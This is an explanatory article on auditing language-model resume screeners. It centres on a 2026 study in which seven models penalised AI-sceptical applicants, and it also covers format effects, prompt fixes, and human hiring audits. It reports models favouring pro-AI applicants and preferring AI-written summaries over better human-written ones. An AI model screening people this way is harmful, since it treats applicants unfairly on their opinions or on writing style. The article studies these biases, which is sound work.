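At temperature zero, sending the same request again adds almost no information, so an auditor needs new resumes, postings or sentences to get new evidence. Even a million such queries to one model describe only that model. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment covered more than 1,300 job advertisements from many employers, so its average is evidence about employers in general. The 24,024 pairs in the GPT-3.5-turbo audit all went to one model. The range of 1.82 to 2.43 points shows how much that model's gap might change with other postings of the same kind, but it does not cover other models.

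The gaps in the table have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points across the fourteen models, while the standard error of each gap is 0.1 to 0.25 points. Adding more resumes would estimate each model's gap more precisely but would not reduce the differences between models, so an auditor with a fixed budget will often learn more by testing another model than by doubling the number of resumes. A precise result for one model can still matter a great deal if many employers use it.

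### Yes or no, a score, or a forced choice

A yes-or-no question resembles a real screening decision, but it misses any preference too weak to change the answer. A score can pick up smaller differences, and an auditor can work out how they would affect an applicant's chance of passing at a given pass mark. In An and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men on a 100-point scale. VoxDev reports that, with a pass mark of 80, this difference would raise Black women's chance of passing by 1.7 percentage points.

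A third format is the forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two candidates. It makes small preferences look large, especially when the candidates are otherwise identical. For example, if a model treats a favourable line about AI as worth 0.1 on some scale of applicant quality, and its comparisons contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, it will nearly always pick the candidate with that line over an otherwise identical one.

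In a same-candidate pair, the model compares two versions of one resume that differ only in the line about AI. The favourable version wins unless the noise outweighs its advantage. With Φ(x) again standing for the share of a bell curve below x, its chance of winning is:

Φ(0.1 / 0.05) = Φ(2) ≈ 98%

In a cross-candidate pair, the resumes belong to two different people, who also differ in experience, training and much else. If those differences in quality have a standard deviation of 1, the chance becomes:

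Φ(0.1 / √(1² + 0.05²)) ≈ Φ(0.1) ≈ 54%

The model's preference is equally strong in both cases. The table gives the results an auditor would get from each format.

| Format | Result of the same 0.1 preference |
|---|---|
| Forced choice, same-candidate pairs | Favourable version wins 98% |
| Forced choice, cross-candidate pairs | Favourable version wins 54% |
| Yes or no, half of critical versions accepted | Callback gap of 5.6 points |
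| Yes or no, a tenth of critical versions accepted | Callback gap of 2.7 points |
| Score | Favourable version scores 0.1 higher |

In the yes-or-no rows, applicants' quality is assumed to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.71, so two random applicants typically differ by as much as in the cross-candidate example.

Auditors sometimes report forced choices as a signed preference score, which is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons and multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means no preference, and 100 means one version always wins. The same 0.1 preference gives a score of 95 for same-candidate pairs and 8 for cross-candidate pairs. A score of 95 is strong evidence that the model has a preference, but it doesn't mean AI sceptics would lose nearly every job they apply for, because real applicants compete against people with different resumes.

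*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) compared forced choices with scores on the same CVs. In the forced-choice test, 22 models each saw two different CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then saw the pair again with the names swapped. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. When the models rated each CV alone from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible, and no model showed a significant difference.

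The order of the candidates also affects the result of a forced choice. The models Rozado tested picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time. By the formula above, being listed first had an effect of about 0.35 standard deviations of the difference between two CVs, twice the effect of a woman's name (about 0.17). Swapping the names kept this from distorting the overall result for gender. An auditor of AI attitudes should likewise put the favourable version first in half the comparisons.

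In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between choices and scores in a task unrelated to hiring. They had four models judge pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. When the models scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

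In another test, the researchers reworded the answer a model had rejected to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering. The model changed its preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored the answers separately. So if enthusiasm for AI sounds more confident than scepticism, a model forced to choose between them could favour the tone and appear to favour the opinion.

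Scores can understate a preference. A model that rates applicants in whole numbers from 1 to 10 may give both versions of an application a 7 even if it slightly favours one. An auditor can use forced choices to find out which version, if either, the model favours, then use scores or yes-or-no decisions to estimate how much that preference disadvantages an applicant.

The effect of a forced choice is real, however, if an employer has a model choose between two finalists, who are usually close in quality by that stage. If the differences in quality have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, the same 0.1 preference gives the AI-favourable candidate a 69% chance of being chosen.

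## What did the first audit of AI attitudes find?

In April 2026 Mao and colleagues published what appears to be the first correspondence audit of attitudes toward AI. They had seven language models make forced choices between versions of an applicant's self-introduction. All seven preferred applicants who trusted AI to those who were sceptical of it, but they did not consistently prefer trusting applicants to neutral ones. The result therefore looks more like a penalty for scepticism than a reward for trust.

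### Four versions of one introduction

The researchers started with a public collection of 2,484 real resumes in 24 job categories. They kept those with a self-introduction of 50 to 500 words and no mention of AI, which left 566. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rewrote each introduction four times, each time using a short description of a different kind of professional.

| Version | View of AI in the description | What else the description contains |
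|---|---|---|
| AI-trusting | "confidence in AI's potential and reliability" | Human judgement is "often inconsistent, slow, or biased"; favours automation and data-driven metrics |
| AI-sceptical | "frequently hallucinative or brittle without strict oversight" | "human judgment, empathy, and context are essential"; favours manual checking |
| Neutral user | "comfortable with AI tools for support" | Documents assumptions, keeps work traceable, reviews it routinely |
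| No mention | "not familiar in AI" | Favours planning, collaboration and meeting deadlines |

The researchers told GPT-4o to change as little as possible, preferably by adding a clause or two or one sentence. It had to keep every skill and achievement, invent no employers or qualifications, and stay within 20% of the original length. In the first three versions the applicant's attitude had to be easy to recognise, while the fourth could not mention AI at all. For the office coordinator at the freight company, an AI-sceptical rewrite might add: "I use AI tools where they save time, but I check their work by hand and leave decisions to people." (This line is invented.)

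GPT-4o also had to list the phrases that conveyed the attitude and report whether its rewrite had followed the description. The researchers used these answers to discard failed rewrites. They describe no other check, so there is no evidence from blinded readers that the four versions expressed their attitudes equally strongly or were equally well written.

### How the choices became scores

The screeners were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Each request gave the model a job title and two introductions, and asked which candidate was stronger on relevance, skills and experience. The model had to write two to four sentences of reasoning and then choose A or B, with no option to declare a tie. The models judged every pair twice, once in each order.

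Mao and colleagues chose this format because the models gave nearly all real resumes high marks, which left little room for scores to differ. But this format can't show how many sceptics would miss an interview.

The researchers averaged the probability a model assigned to each version over the two orders. If a model didn't provide probabilities, they counted the chosen version as 100% and the rejected one as 0%. The version with the higher average won, unless the averages were less than 0.2 percentage points apart, which they recorded as a tie.

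That threshold is very low. Suppose a model nearly always picks whichever candidate comes first, giving the AI-trusting version a 99% probability when it is first and 2% when it is second. That version averages 50.5%, against 49.5% for the sceptical version, so it gets a full win even though the model chose the first candidate both times. If a model whose probabilities are not available behaved the same way, the researchers would record a tie, so the scores of different models are not strictly comparable.

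### A consistent penalty for scepticism

The table gives signed preference scores (wins minus losses, as a percentage). A positive score favours the version named first.

| Screener | Trusting v. sceptical | Neutral v. sceptical | No mention v. sceptical | Trusting v. neutral | Trusting v. no mention | Neutral v. no mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +51 | +46 | +9 | +15 | +55 | +43 |
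| GPT-4o | +81 | +79 | +13 | +37 | +81 | +81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +55 | +62 | +54 | +6 | +34 | +47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +56 | +81 | +58 | −34 | +51 | +72 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +42 | +16 | +6 | +3 | +17 | +9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 | +72 | +62 | −2 | +33 | +50 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +53 | +72 | +21 | +16 | +60 | +70 |

GPT-4o's score of +81 is the percentage of pairs in which it chose the AI-trusting version minus the percentage in which it chose the sceptical one. If there were no ties, it chose the trusting version in about 90% of pairs and the sceptical one in about 10%. If a tenth of the pairs were ties, the shares would be 85.5% and 4.5%.

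With 566 resumes, chance can move a score by up to about 8 points in either direction. Every model's preference for trusting over sceptical applicants was far larger than that. The version that never mentions AI also beat the sceptical version in all seven models, but Claude 3 Haiku's score of +6 could be due to chance.

Praise for AI had no such consistent effect. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast preferred the AI-trusting applicant to the neutral one, while Gemini 3 Flash clearly preferred the neutral one. The other three models' scores were small enough that they could be due to chance. Mao and colleagues suggest that some models may have found the neutral version stronger or more strategic.

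The comparison between the neutral and the sceptical applicant is the best test of the effect of scepticism, because both applicants know AI tools and mention them. The neutral applicant won in every model, by 16 to 81 points.

The comparison between the sceptic and the applicant who never mentions AI is harder to interpret because the sceptic both mentions AI, which the models tended to reward, and criticises it, which they tended to penalise. GPT-4o preferred the neutral user to the no-mention applicant by 81 points, so mentioning AI was evidently a large advantage with that model. It preferred the no-mention applicant to the sceptic by only 13 points, but the sceptic may have gained nearly as much from mentioning AI as she lost from criticising it, so the small gap doesn't show that GPT-4o was nearly indifferent to scepticism.

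In their written reasoning, the models often described the non-sceptical applicant as more "efficient" or "strategic", or as a better fit for modern ways of working. They tended to treat remarks about human oversight as less relevant to the job. These explanations are useful, but they may not be what determined the models' choices.

### What happens between two different applicants?

Mao and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of different candidates from the same job category. Suppose Ana and Ben are both accountants. The model first compares Ana's AI-trusting introduction with Ben's sceptical one, then Ana's sceptical introduction with Ben's trusting one. If Ana wins both times, her other qualities decided the result, and the researchers record a tie between the attitudes. The AI-trusting attitude wins only if it changes who is chosen, or at least shifts the averaged probabilities in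 its favour.

| Screener | Trusting v. sceptical, same candidate | Trusting v. sceptical, different candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +50.7 | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o | +80.7 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +54.6 | +7.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +55.7 | +2.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +42.0 | +19.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45.2 | +0.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +52.7 | +3.6 |

The much smaller scores are expected, since a forced choice between near-identical applicants magnifies any preference. In every hundred pairs, GPT-4o chose the trusting applicant about 6 more times than the sceptical one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.5 means a lead of about three pairs in total, if the researchers compared roughly as many pairs as they had resumes, which is no evidence of a preference. But the model preferred neutral applicants to sceptical ones by 5 points, so it may still have penalised scepticism slightly.

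Mao and colleagues conclude that the preference is generally not strong enough to override substantive differences in qualifications. This is true of most of the models, but Claude 3 Haiku's score of 19 is large enough to matter to applicants, even though that model had the weakest preference in same-candidate pairs. One possible reason is that it distinguished less between strong and weak candidates, which would have left more pairs in which the attitude could determine the choice.

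### Chefs and fitness trainers

Mao and colleagues split GPT-4o's same-candidate results by job category and found that the preferences ran in broadly the same direction across categories, even for chefs and fitness workers. They argue that if the models were simply rewarding a useful skill, the advantage should be concentrated in jobs that involve AI. They take the results as a sign that GPT-4o does not adjust enough for how relevant AI is to the job.

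The argument is reasonable, but forced choices are a poor way to test it. In the earlier worked example, a preference worth 0.1 was enough to win 98% of same-candidate pairs. If GPT-4o gave a trusting attitude that weight for chefs and ten times as much for data analysts, the trusting version would win almost every time in both jobs, and the results would hide how much the model had adjusted for relevance. A score or a yes-or-no decision would be more likely to reveal the difference.

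Each job also has few resumes, 24 on average. If GPT-4o had simply written the AI-trusting versions better, they would win in every occupation too.

### What else differed between the versions?

Besides doubting AI, the applicant in the AI-sceptical description values empathy and context, prefers manual checking, and insists that humans make the decisions. A model might reject her because of her slow working methods or an implied reluctance to delegate. The neutral applicant documents her assumptions and keeps her work traceable, which would appeal to many employers whatever they thought of AI. These habits could explain part of her advantage over the sceptic and part of her win over the AI-trusting applicant in Gemini 3 Flash.

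Mao and colleagues argue that hostile wording can't explain the penalty, because they asked for a professional and constructive tone in every version. That instruction makes hostility a less likely explanation, but they did not have readers rate the tone. The description of the sceptic they gave GPT-4o also calls AI tools brittle and prone to hallucination (making things up), and some of that may have made its way into the rewrites.

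The no-mention applicant's unfamiliarity with AI may matter less than it seems. GPT-4o could not mention AI in that version, so a screener could infer the unfamiliarity only from the lack of any reference to AI, and the original resumes don't mention AI either. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o could add a sentence about planning or reliability instead, so the no-mention version may differ from the original in ways unrelated to AI. The study doesn't include the unedited introductions as a comparison, so it can't show whether adding a sceptical sentence hurts an applicant more than leaving the introduction unchanged.

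The screeners also saw only the introductions and a job title, without full resumes or a job description. In a full resume, a sentence about AI would appear alongside a work history, qualifications and references, so its effect might well be smaller. The same limit applies to the comparison of different applicants, since a candidate who won with both attitudes won on her introduction alone.

GPT-4o wrote all four versions and was also one of the screeners. It had by far the largest preference for the AI-trusting version. A general preference for its own text would not explain this, since it wrote the other versions too, but it may have written the AI-trusting one in a style that it rates highly. Having another model write the versions would be a simple way to check.

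There was also only one description for each attitude, so a quirk in the AI-sceptical one could affect all 566 sceptical versions.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how much wording and layout can matter when the facts stay the same. They created 102 fictitious applicants for 17 occupations and wrote each resume in five forms: plain bullet points, a wordier version, continuous paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and one with layout errors typical of file conversion. An automatic check removed versions that had lost or gained relevant facts. Six small open-weight models then scored each resume separately, and the researchers compared the scores of applicants for the same job.

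Changing the form of the resumes changed the result in 29% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model. The researchers examined Qwen2.5-7B in more detail and found that redundant summary sentences changed 25% of its results and AI polish changed 40%. Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate model, gave the stronger candidate the higher score 78% of the time, but 30% of its results changed with the form.

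These figures show that a rewrite is risky even when it preserves every fact. They don't explain the penalty for scepticism by themselves, because random changes would mostly cancel out over 566 resumes. Rewriting alone could produce a score of +81 only if the sceptical versions were consistently worse written or in a style that the model rates lower. Chen and Xiao also tested small models, and larger ones may be more stable.

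### The authors' own caveats

Mao and colleagues note that they tested only one attitude, trust, and that enthusiasm, familiarity or a preference for human oversight might produce different results. They also accept that a screener's preference for some attitudes toward AI isn't always unfair. Positive language about AI may signal adaptability or experience with new tools, and remarks about oversight may be irrelevant to some jobs. They call for experts to judge how relevant each attitude is to the job, and for experiments that separate the effect of attitude from the effects of professionalism and general positivity.

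The researchers present the work as a preliminary investigation and a reason to run audits, and warn against reading it as direct evidence about real organisations. The warning applies especially to the paper's second half, in which GPT-4o played company boards whose five members shared one attitude toward AI. The AI-trusting board approved 86.5% of deliberately flawed proposals, while the AI-sceptical board approved 14.9%. Because the researchers assigned these attitudes, the difference describes how GPT-4o plays the roles, not how a company full of AI enthusiasts would behave.

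### Can a better prompt remove the preference?

Mao and colleagues tried three changes to the screening prompt, on GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash.

The simplest test changed the screener's identity. The standard prompt tells the model that it is an "AI-powered resume screener", which might encourage it to side with applicants who like AI. The researchers instead told it to act as a human HR expert. GPT-4o's scores moved by about 5 points at most, and its preference for trusting over sceptical applicants fell only from 81 to 79. Telling GPT-4o that it is an AI therefore explains little of its preference.

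They also kept the AI identity and told the model to "disregard any expressed enthusiasm, flattery, or skepticism" about AI unless the job required it as a technical skill.

The most elaborate change, which the researchers call Merit-Attitude Factorization, separates merit from attitude toward AI. The model marks each candidate from 0 to 10 on skills, impact and professionalism, and gives a further mark for attitude. The candidate with the higher average across the first three marks wins. The skills mark excludes competence with AI.

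| Comparison | GPT-4o: standard | GPT-4o: told to ignore attitude | GPT-4o: merit scored separately | Gemini 3 Flash: standard | Gemini 3 Flash: told to ignore attitude | Gemini 3 Flash: merit scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting v. sceptical | +81 | +59 | +54 | +56 | +18 | +44 |
| Neutral v. sceptical | +79 | +92 | +78 | +81 | +77 | +69 |
| No mention v. sceptical | +13 | +82 | +63 | +58 | +87 | +80 |
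| Trusting v. neutral | +37 | −42 | −11 | −34 | −79 | −51 |
| Trusting v. no mention | +81 | +4 | +14 | +51 | −58 | +16 |
| Neutral v. no mention | +81 | +74 | +50 | +72 | +37 | +44 |

Telling GPT-4o to ignore attitudes increased the no-mention applicant's lead over the sceptical applicant from 13 points to 82. The gap between trusting and sceptical applicants narrowed from 81 points to 59, so an employer who checked only that comparison might have thought the instruction was helping.

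When the prompt said that opinions about AI were irrelevant, results mostly shifted against applicants who expressed one (the trusting and sceptical) relative to those who didn't (the neutral and no-mention). In GPT-4o, all four comparisons between these groups shifted this way. In Gemini 3 Flash, three did and the fourth barely changed. The models may have marked applicants down for including something irrelevant. If so, the instruction gave the models a new reason to penalise the attitude instead of removing it from the decision.

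Scoring merit separately worked better, but only on some comparisons. In GPT-4o, it greatly reduced the trusting applicant's lead over the no-mention applicant, and it cut the neutral applicant's lead over the no-mention applicant from 81 to 50. However, the neutral applicant's lead over the sceptic barely changed, and the no-mention applicant's lead over the sceptic rose from 13 to 63.

Mao and colleagues suggest that remarks about human oversight express both an attitude and a real ability to supervise AI, and that the method may discard the evidence of ability along with the attitude. Alternatively, the sceptic may have been getting credit for her knowledge of AI under the standard prompt. Once the skills mark excluded that knowledge, nothing offset the penalty for her scepticism. The results fit both explanations.

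The researchers also combined separate scoring with the instruction to ignore attitudes. For GPT-4o, they report exactly 43.16 for three of the six comparisons, which looks like a copying error, so those figures are not safe to use. For Gemini 3 Flash, the combination almost eliminated neutral applicants' advantage over no-mention applicants, but no-mention applicants' lead over sceptics rose to 92, and trusting applicants now lost to no-mention applicants by 65. A prompt that fixes one comparison can therefore make another much worse, so an employer testing such a fix needs to check all of them.

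### Newer models and later evidence

Most of the models in the audit are being retired. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 3 Haiku stopped working on the company's own platforms on 20 April 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. xAI redirects requests for Grok 4.1 Fast to Grok 4.3, according to its *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, so a researcher who reran the old code would be testing a different Grok model, perhaps without noticing.

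The study by Mao and colleagues also can't be repeated exactly on current Claude models. They set the temperature to zero to limit randomness, but Anthropic no longer lets users adjust it on its newer models. A replication would have to send each request several times and average the answers.

The audit gives only a weak indication of what newer models might do. It includes one older and one newer model each from Google and Anthropic, which is far too few to establish a trend, and the two Anthropic models belong to different product lines. In same-candidate pairs, the preference for neutral over sceptical applicants was stronger in the newer model, rising from 62 to 81 for Google and from 16 to 72 for Anthropic. In pairs of different candidates, it was weaker in the newer model, falling from 5.9 to 3.2 for Google and from 17.2 to 5.0 for Anthropic. The newer models may have favoured neutral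 applicants more consistently but given attitude less weight against other differences between applicants.

No one appears to have published a replication of the audit by early December 2026. Later resume audits, such as the one Keita and colleagues released in November, have varied other attributes.

The closest related evidence concerns jobs rather than applicants. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models to estimate salaries for real US jobs. They formed 495 pairs by matching AI jobs with other jobs of the same occupation, state, industry and wage level, then swapped the job titles and kept the other details the same. An AI-related title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs actually paid only 2.7% more.

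In a separate test, Trabelsi and colleagues asked the models for advice on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what business to start. AI appeared in 75% of their lists of five recommendations, usually in first place. There is no correct rate to compare this with, since AI may often be a good recommendation.

The salary result is more informative, because it shows that mentioning AI can raise a model's estimate when nothing else changes. This is consistent with the advantage that Mao and colleagues found for neutral users of AI over applicants who never mention it. The result tells us less about the penalty for scepticism, because a job title does not show what its holder thinks of AI.

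## Is it the attitude, or the skill and style that come with it?

A lower score for AI sceptics may have little to do with their opinion. The model might treat scepticism as a sign of weak AI skills, favour anything connected with AI, or penalise the cautious wording people tend to use when expressing doubt. An auditor can test these explanations because each would produce a different pattern of results. Research on other questions gives some idea of how much of the gap each could explain.

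### Do human employers value AI skills?

A screener can penalise sceptics for a presumed lack of AI skills only if it gives those skills some weight. Language models learn from human writing, so how much human employers value them is a reasonable place to start. Two British correspondence audits on this question had very different results.

For *Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects*, Drydakis (2024) recruited four real economics students at an English university, two men and two women. In each pair, one student had taken a module on AI in business and the other a business module that taught conventional data analysis. All four were 21, White British and unmarried, had the same class of degree, and mentioned no paid work. The research team sent each pair's applications to the same firms between August and December 2022.

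| | Firms | Invited both | Invited only the AI student | Invited only the other student | Interview rate with AI module | Interview rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 680 | 181 | 188 | 8 | 54% | 28% |
| Women | 658 | 190 | 141 | 22 | 50% | 32% |

The gap is 26 percentage points for men and 18 for women, which is large for one module of 12 lectures and eight seminars. The students with the AI module also got interviews for jobs that advertised about 10% higher hourly pay.

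Firpo, Niemann and Danilov sent 1,185 resumes to British vacancies and listed advanced AI qualifications on a random half of them. *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills* (Firpo, Niemann and Danilov, 2025) reports that the qualifications had no significant effect on callbacks overall. An earlier draft, *Do AI skills improve employment chances?* (Danilov, Firpo and Niemann, 2024), reports that employers invited 8.75% of applicants with AI skills to an interview and 7.28% of those without. That gap of 1.5 points has a standard error of 1.6, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1.7 to 4.6 points. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but not one of 18 or 26 points.

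| | Drydakis | Firpo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | August to December 2022 | March to November 2021 |
| Applicants | Four real students with no paid experience | Fictitious applicants with a master's degree and a year's experience |
| AI signal | A paragraph on an AI module, in place of one on another module | AI items added to five parts of the resume |
| Jobs | Entry-level business jobs | Entry-level jobs in six fields, including IT, engineering and logistics |
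| Applications per firm | Two | One |
| Interview rate without AI | 30% | 7% |
| Interview rate with AI | 52% | 9% |

The results conflict partly because the interview rates differ. When employers reject nearly everyone, even a strong advantage produces few extra interviews. By the bell-curve rule used earlier, an advantage as large as the one Drydakis found for women would have raised a 7.3% interview rate to about 16%, a gap of 9 points instead of 18. That is still about twice the largest effect consistent with the other experiment.

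Firm size could explain much of the rest. Drydakis estimates that the AI module raised the interview rate by about 6 points at small and medium-sized firms, and that the increase was about 36 points greater at large firms. An audit that mostly reached smaller firms would therefore find a much smaller benefit.

Sending two applications to each firm may also have enlarged the gap. The employer received two very similar applications from the same university on the same day, and the module was the most obvious difference between them. If the employer had room for only one applicant, the module could decide the choice. Employers who received a single resume from Firpo and colleagues had no matching application to compare it with.

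Drydakis's estimates also rest on two students of each sex. If one student's letter was slightly better than the other's, hundreds of firms saw the same difference, and applying to more firms would not average it out. A pilot study offers some reassurance, since 85 HR and business managers rated the applications with and without AI almost equally for analytical skill, business skill and overall quality. But Drydakis didn't vary the applicants' other qualifications, so nobody can apply Neumark's correction for differences in the spread of unseen productivity.

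ChatGPT is unlikely to explain the conflict, because it was released on 30 November 2022, after most of the later fieldwork. The way each team added the AI signal makes the conflict harder to explain. Firpo and colleagues added AI items to the resumes without removing anything, so those applicants had more to offer, which should have helped them.

The effect of AI skills may also depend on the kind of job. Firpo and colleagues report some significant benefits in engineering and marketing. In the draft, interview rates in marketing were 16% with AI skills and 7% without, while in IT they were 5% with AI skills and 10% without. Each figure comes from about 100 applications, and six separate tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive, so the benefit in marketing and the apparent penalty in IT could both be due to chance.

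### More recent evidence from recruiters

Both audits predate the widespread use of chatbots at work. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) reports an experiment from August and September 2025 in which 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in the UK and the United States, chose between pairs of fictitious CVs. AI skills raised an applicant's chance of being chosen by about 8 to 15 percentage points. Adding a certificate usually helped little more than just stating the skill. The Microsoft AI Economy Institute funded the work.

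The benefit depended on the job and on the recruiter. It was largest for software engineers and smallest for graphic designers, for whom simply claiming AI skills made almost no difference. In their written comments, 44% of recruiters hiring designers were negative about AI skills, against 22% of those hiring software engineers. Recruiters who used AI daily or weekly chose the AI-skilled software engineer nearly 75% of the time, while those who seldom used it gave the skill much less weight. Skill and attitude are hard to separate even with human recruiters, because a recruiter who relies on AI may better understand what the skill is worth, or may just like applicants who share the habit.

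These were hypothetical choices, and people may overstate how much AI skills count. Danilov and colleagues showed the resumes from their study to 771 people with hiring experience and asked how many of 50 employers had invited each applicant to an interview. The average guess was 31 for the resume with AI skills and 29 for the one without. The true figure was about 4 for both. *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability* is a registered plan for a field experiment with fictitious applications between February and August 2026. Its results could give a better idea of what employers do now.

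In the same survey, AI skills affected what people inferred about an applicant's other abilities. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the applicant with AI skills higher for advanced digital skills (4.01 against 3.48) and cognitive skills (4.01 against 3.84), and slightly lower for social skills (3.74 against 3.81). A model might make similar inferences from an applicant's opinion about AI, but these respondents were judging qualifications rather than opinions.

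### How large a penalty could a guess about skill explain?

The value of a skill sets a limit on how much an applicant can lose by seeming not to have it. Suppose a screener gives marks, and adds credit for AI skill in proportion to how likely the applicant is to have it:

score = marks for everything else + (chance of having the skill × value of the skill)

If an AI-favourable and an AI-sceptical applicant differ only in that chance, the gap between them is:

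gap = (chance for the favourable applicant − chance for the sceptic) × value of the skill

The screener's estimates of each candidate's chance of having the skill can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so a guess about skill can't create a score gap larger than the skill's value. If the skill is worth 4 marks and the sceptic scores 6 marks lower, at least 2 of those marks must have another cause. If the skill is worth 10 marks, a guess about skill could explain all 6, but only if the estimates differ by 60 percentage points, such as 80% for the enthusiast and 20% for the sceptic.

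To measure how much a screener values AI skill, an auditor needs one resume that demonstrates the skill and another that rules it out, perhaps with the line "I have not used AI tools at work." A resume that doesn't mention AI is a poor substitute for the second, because the screener may give it partial credit. Neither resume should include an opinion about AI. The auditor has to run the test separately for each job, since the same skill may be worth a lot in a software company and nothing in a kitchen.

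This limit covers only AI skill. If a screener treats scepticism as a sign of slow learning or poor judgement, the penalty could exceed it, and the auditor would have to measure the value of those qualities too. The line that rules out AI skill may also sound like a refusal to use AI, which would overstate the skill's value.

Studies of human employers barely limit how much of a penalty for scepticism could reflect a presumed lack of AI skill. An employer like the average one in the study by Firpo and colleagues would have little reason to penalise a sceptic for lacking AI skill, but a large firm like those Drydakis studied might have a strong one. Language models probably give some credit for experience with AI. In the audit by Mao and colleagues, every model preferred applicants who used AI but were neutral about it to applicants who never mentioned it, although for one model the difference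 was only just larger than chance would explain.

However, that audit does not fit a simple version of the skill explanation, in which any mention of AI suggests skill. Sceptics should then have beaten applicants who never mentioned AI, but they tended to lose to them. For skill to explain this result, the screener would have to infer that a critic of AI is less skilled than someone who says nothing about it. That is possible, since a person who distrusts AI may have tried it and given up, but the screener would be inferring low skill from the attitude rather than from a lack of experience.

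An auditor can separate skill from attitude by using the lines about the invoice tool, which show that both the favourable and the critical applicant can use AI. The evidence should be strong enough to leave little doubt about either applicant's skill, such as a measured result from a past job.

### A preference for the subject of AI

Models may also favour AI as a subject. Besides the rise of about 10% in predicted salaries for AI job titles, Trabelsi and colleagues found a similar tendency when they had models estimate how many degrees and certificates American university and college programmes award each year. The ratio of predicted to actual awards was about 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar programmes in other areas of computing. This comparison makes a general preference for technology a less likely explanation for the salary result. All 11 models overestimated in AI's favour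 in both tests, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, so the tendency isn't limited to the older models that Mao and colleagues tested.

But an AI sceptic can hold an AI job, and the salary prompts described no applicant, so they can't show how a model treats an applicant's opinion. Some of the 10% may also be due to other words in the job titles. The swap replaced the whole title because the records contained too few pairs of jobs whose titles differed only by a mention of AI.

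A preference for the subject would help a critic of AI as well as an enthusiast, since both write about it. It therefore predicts a different order from a penalty for the opinion:

| What affects the score | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Only whether AI comes up | Neutral users and critics tie, and both beat applicants who never mention AI |
| Only the opinion | Neutral users tie with applicants who never mention AI, and both beat critics |
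| Both | Neutral users come first, and the order of the other two depends on which effect is larger |

Mao and colleagues' results look most like the last row, with the penalty for criticising AI usually larger than the benefit of mentioning it. A preference for AI as a subject can help explain why neutral users did so well against applicants who never mentioned it, but not why critics did worse than both groups.

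The preference could be broader, with a model associating AI with progress and therefore treating criticism of AI as a mistake. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this association from public discussion of AI, and that training them to give agreeable, ambitious answers may have strengthened it. They also cite a survey-based study in which language models expressed more positive attitudes than people did toward artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks). If a model marks down an applicant because her view conflicts with the one in its training data, the attitude itself is affecting the decision, so the association would be a reason for the penalty rather than a rival explanation.

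An auditor can separate the subject from the opinion by making both applicants mention AI equally often and changing only the judgement. The auditor can also vary the job title, for example by changing "office coordinator" to "AI operations coordinator" in half of the favourable resumes and half of the critical ones, while keeping the duties the same. If the new title adds 3 marks to both applicants' scores and the critic still scores 5 marks lower, the model favours the subject of AI and separately penalises the critical opinion. If the title helps only the enthusiast, the model may be responding to how well the opinion fits the job, since a critic in an AI job can look inconsistent.

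### Does it matter who wrote the text?

Language models often prefer text that a language model wrote. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 resumes that people had written before such models were in wide use. They removed the summary at the top of each resume and had a model write a new one from the rest. The same model then compared the two summaries, without the resume, and chose the one it judged stronger.

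The researchers measured self-preference as how often a model chose its own summary minus how often it chose the human one, so a score of 82% means that the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time. After they adjusted for length, vocabulary, tone and similar features, the five largest models scored 67% to 82%. The smaller models had much weaker preferences, and the smallest had none.

Better writing could explain some of this, since no set of measured features captures everything that makes a summary good. To check, the researchers had 18 people compare pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B tended to choose their own summaries even when people thought the human-written one was better. The preference persisted, though it was usually weaker, when the models only polished the original summary instead of writing a new one.

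The term "self-preference" is less accurate when a model chooses between its own summaries and another model's. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points, and LLaMA 3.3-70B was close to indifferent between its own summaries and GPT-4o's. These models may largely be favouring a polished style that many of them share.

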